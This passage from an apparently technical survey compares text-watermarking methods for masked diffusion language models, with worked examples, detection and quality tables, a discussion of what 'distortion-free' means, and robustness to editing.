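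Generating from left to right would restore the context but give up the free choice of order. Using the same green list at every position would require no context, but Gloaguen and colleagues warn that such a watermark is easier to forge or remove and that its false-positive rate is not controlled.

### Averaging over possible neighbors

Gloaguen and colleagues' own method takes advantage of the fact that the denoiser has a distribution for the missing neighbor. The program raises a token's score by δ times the probability that the token will turn out green. It adds a second bonus, δ times the probability that the token will make its right neighbor green. In the version that uses one previous token as context, the new probability of token v is proportional to

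p(v) · exp(δ · P(left neighbor makes v green) + δ · P(v makes right neighbor green))

In an invented example, the text so far is "The film is set in" and the next positions are masked. The denoiser gives the first masked position a probability of 0.5 for "Los", 0.3 for "New" and 0.2 for "San". "Angeles", a candidate for the second position, is green after "Los" and "San" but red after "New", so its probability of being green is 0.7. The token after it will be a comma (0.6) or "and" (0.4), and "Angeles" makes only the comma green, so the probability that the next token is green is 0.6. With δ = 4, the raw score of "Angeles" rises by 4 × (0.7 + 0.6) = 5.2. Once "Los" is in place, the bonus for "Angeles" being green is the same as in the ordinary green-list method. The detector is also the same as in that method.

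The tests used 600 prompts, a temperature of 0.5 and a random unmasking order. The answers averaged 275 tokens for LLaDA and 213 for Dream.

| Model and watermark | Detected at 1% false positives | Perplexity | GPT-4o score (out of 10) | Mean accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | – | 4.8 | 8.95 | 59.4% |
| LLaDA, known neighbors only | 63% | 6.9 | 8.48 | 55.5% |
| LLaDA, averaged neighbors | 99% | 6.7 | 8.43 | 56.0% |
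| Dream, none | – | 7.0 | 8.45 | 50.4% |
| Dream, known neighbors only | 49% | 9.7 | 7.95 | 35.8% |
| Dream, averaged neighbors | 99% | 10.2 | 7.76 | 50.1% |

Averaging clearly makes the watermark easier to detect for about the same loss of quality. With LLaDA, it made a text of about 50 tokens as detectable as one of about 350 tokens under the simple adaptation. The loss of quality is larger than the paper's word "minimal" suggests, since perplexity rises by 40% or more and LLaDA loses 3.4 points of accuracy. The new method's advantage nearly disappears when tokens are unmasked from left to right instead of in random order, because the left neighbor has then always been unmasked already.

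### Using both neighbors

DMark, the method of Wu and colleagues, also uses the right neighbor. If "Angeles" is in place and the position before it is empty, DMark can check which candidates for that position would make "Angeles" green. If "Los" would and "New" would not, "Los" gets the bonus. A token with two known neighbors can get the bonus twice. If a neighbor is missing, DMark uses the denoiser's most likely prediction in its place. A wrong prediction wastes the bonus, for example if the denoiser predicts "the" but later writes "deep".

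These are the detection rates at 1% false positives for texts of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2:

| Context used | LLaDA, web text | LLaDA, questions | Dream, web text | Dream, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known left neighbor | 49.6% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Known or guessed left neighbor | 54.2% | 76.0% | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| Known neighbors on both sides | 74.2% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
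| Known or guessed neighbors on both sides | 92.0% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Using the token to the right helps detection more than guessing does, and combining the two helps most. For LLaDA's answers to questions, raising the watermark strength δ from 1 to 2 increased the detection rate from 41.8% to 99.2%, but also increased perplexity from 4.47 to 6.34. At δ = 5, detection was perfect but perplexity reached 15.15.

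Checking every candidate against the token to its right would be slow, so DMark stores the color of every pair of tokens in a table. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs about 16 billion entries. *LR-DWM* (Raban, Fetaya and Chechik, 2026) measured the memory use of several watermarks and found that DMark nearly doubled the peak. At one byte per entry, the table would take about as much memory as the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, which would explain the doubling.

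LR-DWM avoids the table by using two keys. The left neighbor determines one green list and the right neighbor determines another. A token gets a bonus for each list it is on. The detector checks both lists for every token and scores the token +1 if it is on both, 0 if it is on one and −1 if it is on neither. In unwatermarked text, the scores average 0 with a variance of 1/2.

This saves memory but makes the watermark harder to detect. If the sampler fills two neighboring positions one after the other, it can match the later token to the earlier one's list, but the earlier token matches the later one's list only by chance because the sampler chose it first. About half of the detector's checks therefore carry no signal. If the others succeed 65% of the time, 200 tokens have a total score of about 30 with a standard deviation of 10, so z is 3.0. DMark makes one check per pair and can apply the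 bonus whichever token comes first, so the same success rate gives a z of 4.24. LR-DWM should therefore need a larger δ.

In practice, this seems to have little effect on text quality, running time or memory use. Raban and colleagues adjusted three watermarks to detect 99% of LLaDA's 300-token texts with a 1% false positive rate. Perplexity was 3.32 for LR-DWM and 3.28 for DMark, with standard errors of about 0.6. It was 6.14 for the averaging method, but the comparison is unfair because averaging needs random sampling, which raises LLaDA's perplexity even without a watermark, while the other two used deterministic sampling. On the same hardware, LR-DWM needed close to the same time and memory as the unwatermarked model, and the averaging method was slower.

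### Steering the order

*dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) leaves the token probabilities alone and changes which position the sampler fills next. The key assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. A token matches if it has a 0 at an even position or a 1 at an odd one. At each step, the denoiser proposes a token for every masked position, and the sampler fills the most confident position whose proposal matches. If no proposal matches, it chooses a position in the usual way. When a position is left masked because its proposal doesn't match, the denoiser may propose a different token there later. The detector counts matches. In unwatermarked text, about half the tokens would match by chance.

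A stronger version tries the most confident matching positions and picks the one that leaves the most matching proposals for the next step. The results below are for LLaDA 1.5 on news text, with outputs of more than 200 tokens.

| Sampling | Watermark | Perplexity | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | None | 4.03 | – |
| Most likely token | dgMARK | 4.44 | 92.0% |
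| Most likely token | dgMARK, three positions tried | 4.75 | 99.5% |
| Random draws | None | 4.21 | – |
| Random draws | dgMARK | 5.27 | 100% |
| Random draws | dgMARK, three positions tried | 5.40 | 100% |

The basic version took 1.16 times as long per token as ordinary generation, and trying three positions took 2.73 times as long. When the original LLaDA chose the most likely tokens, the basic version lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 79.7% to 78.7%, but the share of programming tasks solved on HumanEval fell from 42.7% to 28.0%. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, but the outputs were only three tokens long, which leaves almost no room for a watermark.

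Hong and No don't claim that dgMARK preserves the model's output distribution. They write that order would make no difference to a perfectly trained model, so the method would be ineffective. However, dgMARK uses the proposed tokens to choose the order, and order makes no difference to a perfect model's output when it is chosen without using them. Suppose two masked positions are independent and each random draw has a 50% chance of matching. With probability 0.75, at least one proposal matches and the sampler keeps a match. It then draws again for the other position, which matches half the time. The expected number of matches is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 out of 2, instead of 1. The watermark would appear even in a perfect model's output, because the sampler discards some draws that don't match. This may be why random draws gave a stronger signal than the most likely tokens.

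### What "distortion-free" can mean

A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over keys, the watermarked sampler produces every text with the same probability as the ordinary sampler. An AR model with fixed settings has one distribution, but a masked diffusion model has a different one for each unmasking policy, so a watermark for it can only be called distortion-free with respect to a specific policy. In the earlier example, "Los Angeles" had a probability of 0.40 when "Los" was filled first and 0.18 when "Angeles" was filled first. A watermark that changes only the order in which tokens are filled can therefore more than halve a phrase's probability without changing any of the model's predictions.

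DUEL could measure part of this effect. When dgMARK uses the most likely tokens, its rule for choosing positions is deterministic, so replaying that rule on human text would show how much the steering lowers the likelihood.

*Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Bagchi, Bhimaraju and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower property, that the watermark preserves the token probabilities in each single draw. For each position, the key generates a random number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the sampler chooses the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The values of r^(1/p) are 0.13, 0.48 and 0.35, so the sampler picks B. Averaged over random keys, it picks B exactly 30% of the time.

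The chosen tokens tend to have high random numbers r, which the detector can regenerate from the key. It averages −ln(1 − r) over the text. The expected value is 1 for unwatermarked text, and the researchers set the threshold at 1.19. On 1,000 prompts with LLaDA, the detector caught 96.0% of watermarked texts with a 2.3% false positive rate.

Despite the proof, the average score from a GPT-4 judge fell from 8.33 to 7.60. A green list changes the probabilities, yet one that detected 94.0% of watermarked texts with a 2.8% false positive rate scored higher, at 8.04.

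Remasking may be part of the explanation. Suppose a position has a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the sampler accepts A but remasks B the first time because its confidence is low. If the prediction doesn't change, an ordinary sampler draws again and ends with B only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. In this watermark, the random numbers depend on the position but not on the step, so the second draw repeats the first and the position ends with B 40% of the time. The finished text therefore doesn't have the ordinary sampler's distribution, even though each draw has the right probabilities. Bagchi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest looking at the remasking strategy to improve quality.

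Averaging over keys also hides repetition that users could notice. With a single key and the same alignment of random numbers, the sampler gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. If an uncertainty method compared several of these samples, they would all agree, even if the model was highly uncertain.

GPT-2 perplexity was a poor guide to quality in this study. For the watermark with the proof, perplexity rose only from 10.39 to 10.65. The strongest green list had a perplexity of 9.88, better than unwatermarked text, but its judge score was 7.22. This weakness of generative perplexity, noted earlier, affects most of the quality figures for watermarks.

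### Watermarking a block at once

*TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) chooses the tokens of a block together. The key assigns each block of 32 tokens to one of 256 states, and each state favors different pairs of tokens. Suppose two neighboring tokens can each be A or B with equal probability. In one state the sampler produces only AA or BB, and in another only AB or BA. Each position is still A half the time, but a detector given the state can check whether the pair fits it.

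To do this for real predictions, TIDEmark uses optimal transport, a method for pairing up distributions with the lowest penalty without changing any of them. Here the distributions are those of the 32 tokens and the state, and a higher detection score means a lower penalty. Considering every combination of tokens would be impossible, so the standard version scores only neighboring pairs and considers 20 candidates per position. The computation then grows in proportion to the length of the block.

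The sampler can apply the watermark at every step or once a block is complete. To watermark a completed block, it saves the distribution from which it last drew each token, then redraws the whole block. This suits models that revise their tokens, because later revisions within the block can't erase the watermark. On a code completion task, this method took 8.5% longer than ordinary generation, while watermarking at every step took 26.8% longer.

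Luxembourg and colleagues prove that redrawing a complete block is distortion-free, but only for each position separately. The redrawn text could still contain mismatches such as "she sell", because a saved prediction may depend on a token that the redraw has replaced. In their control experiment, redrawing each token independently without a watermark lowered the similarity of LLaDA's code to the reference from 58.0 to 55.0. With the watermark it was 55.3, so the redraw appears to account for essentially all of the loss.

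An optional tilt favors high-scoring blocks more strongly. It improves detection but gives up the guarantee.

### Which results are comparable?

The detection rates quoted so far come from texts of different lengths, at different temperatures and false-positive rates, and the perplexities come from different scoring models. Both are useful for comparing watermarks within a study but not between studies.

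Luxembourg and colleagues tested several methods on the same tasks, with largely matched samplers. The table gives detection rates for LLaDA at a 5% false positive rate, each followed by the quality of the watermarked output. Quality means overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L) for news, similarity to the reference for code completion, and the share of tasks solved for HumanEval.

| Watermark | News summaries | Code completion | HumanEval |
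|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 26.9 | – / 58.0 | – / 35.4% |
| Green list, seeded by position | 59.5% / 26.1 | 15.0% / 55.8 | 43.3% / 19.5% |
| Random numbers by position | 79.5% / 26.2 | 27.0% / 56.6 | 55.5% / 24.4% |
| dgMARK | 91.0% / 26.3 | 29.0% / 55.5 | 81.1% / 22.0% |
| TIDEmark, complete blocks | 63.5% / 26.4 | 52.1% / 55.3 | 26.2% / 26.8% |
| TIDEmark, complete blocks, tilted | 89.0% / 26.3 | 82.4% / 51.9 | 54.3% / 22.0% |

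No method is best in every test. On HumanEval, dgMARK and tilted TIDEmark solved the same share of tasks, but dgMARK was much easier to detect. TIDEmark did better on code completion, though tilting reduced similarity somewhat. With LLaDA 2.1, a newer model that can revise its tokens, even the simple green list detected 99.5% of news summaries, compared with 99.0% for tilted TIDEmark, and the summaries were equally good.

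Working code is still the hardest text to watermark. LLaDA 2.1 solved 84.2% of HumanEval tasks without a watermark. With untilted TIDEmark it solved 79.3%, but the detector found the watermark in only 14.6% of the outputs. Tilting raised detection to 80.5% but cut the share of tasks solved to 34.8%.

The false-positive rates also apply only to the kind of text used to set the threshold. When Luxembourg and colleagues tested unwatermarked code completions against thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on other tasks, 9% to 10% of the completions exceeded them. Someone checking student programs with a threshold set on news summaries could therefore make about twice as many false accusations as expected.

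### After editing

Most of these watermarks remained detectable after light editing in their developers' tests. DMark detected 84% to 88% of texts at 1% false positives after random edits to 20% of the tokens. LR-DWM detected 95% to 97% after random deletion or substitution of 20% of the words, but its tests used longer texts and a larger δ than DMark's. Detection with the averaging method remained strong until edits reached about 30% of the words. The method was particularly robust to replacements that fit the context, because it favors tokens that would be green after several likely neighbors.

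Luxembourg and colleagues again provide a common test, using LLaDA's news summaries with 20% of the words edited. The thresholds gave a 5% false positive rate on unedited text.

| Watermark | ROUGE-L lost before editing | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution | Back-translation | Full rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DWM | 0.66 | 20.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| DMark | 3.70 | 82.5% | 83.0% | 79.5% | 70.0% | 11.0% |
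| dgMARK | 0.64 | 30.0% | 35.5% | 46.5% | 26.0% | 14.5% |
| TIDEmark, strongly tilted | 2.36 | 70.0% | 79.5% | 97.5% | 72.0% | 18.0% |

The two robust watermarks also damaged the summaries most, so the table partly compares watermark strengths rather than methods. LR-DWM's low figures, for example, probably reflect a weaker setting than the one in its paper. Some differences follow from the design. In this test, TIDEmark's states depend on the block's position, so it tolerates replaced words better than added or missing ones. DMark depends only on neighboring tokens, and the three kinds of edit affect it about equally.

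Detection rates for fully rewritten text were not far above the false-positive rate, and some were below it. DMark did better with LLaDA 2.1, detecting 51% of rewritten answers to finance questions. Watermarks are also easier to detect in longer texts, because even a faint pattern adds up over many tokens. But failing to find a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Energy-based and concept-level models

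All the tests above used masked diffusion models, so we can only reason about how well the methods would work for other families. If a concept-level model has a decoder that writes from left to right, the ordinary green list should work inside the decoder. The watermark would affect the wording but not the choice of idea. An energy-based model that selects from an AR model's proposals could use watermarked proposals, but selecting by energy might favor those with fewer green tokens.

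Watermarks for image diffusion hide a pattern in continuous noise. As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, this can't work for models that operate directly on tokens. It might work for continuous text diffusion if the pattern survived when vectors were converted to words.

A more general approach is to generate several candidates for each chunk of text and choose among them partly by watermark score. Luxembourg and colleagues describe two existing methods that do this, WaterMax and WaterSearch. The approach needs only samples, which every family of models can provide. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens as ten sentences of 20, and a program generates ten candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the most green tokens. The best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a z-score of about 4.9 over ten sentences. This requires generating ten times as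 much text. The candidates must also differ, so the method would fail with a concept model trained by regression, which predicts the same vector every time, unless the decoder varied the wording.
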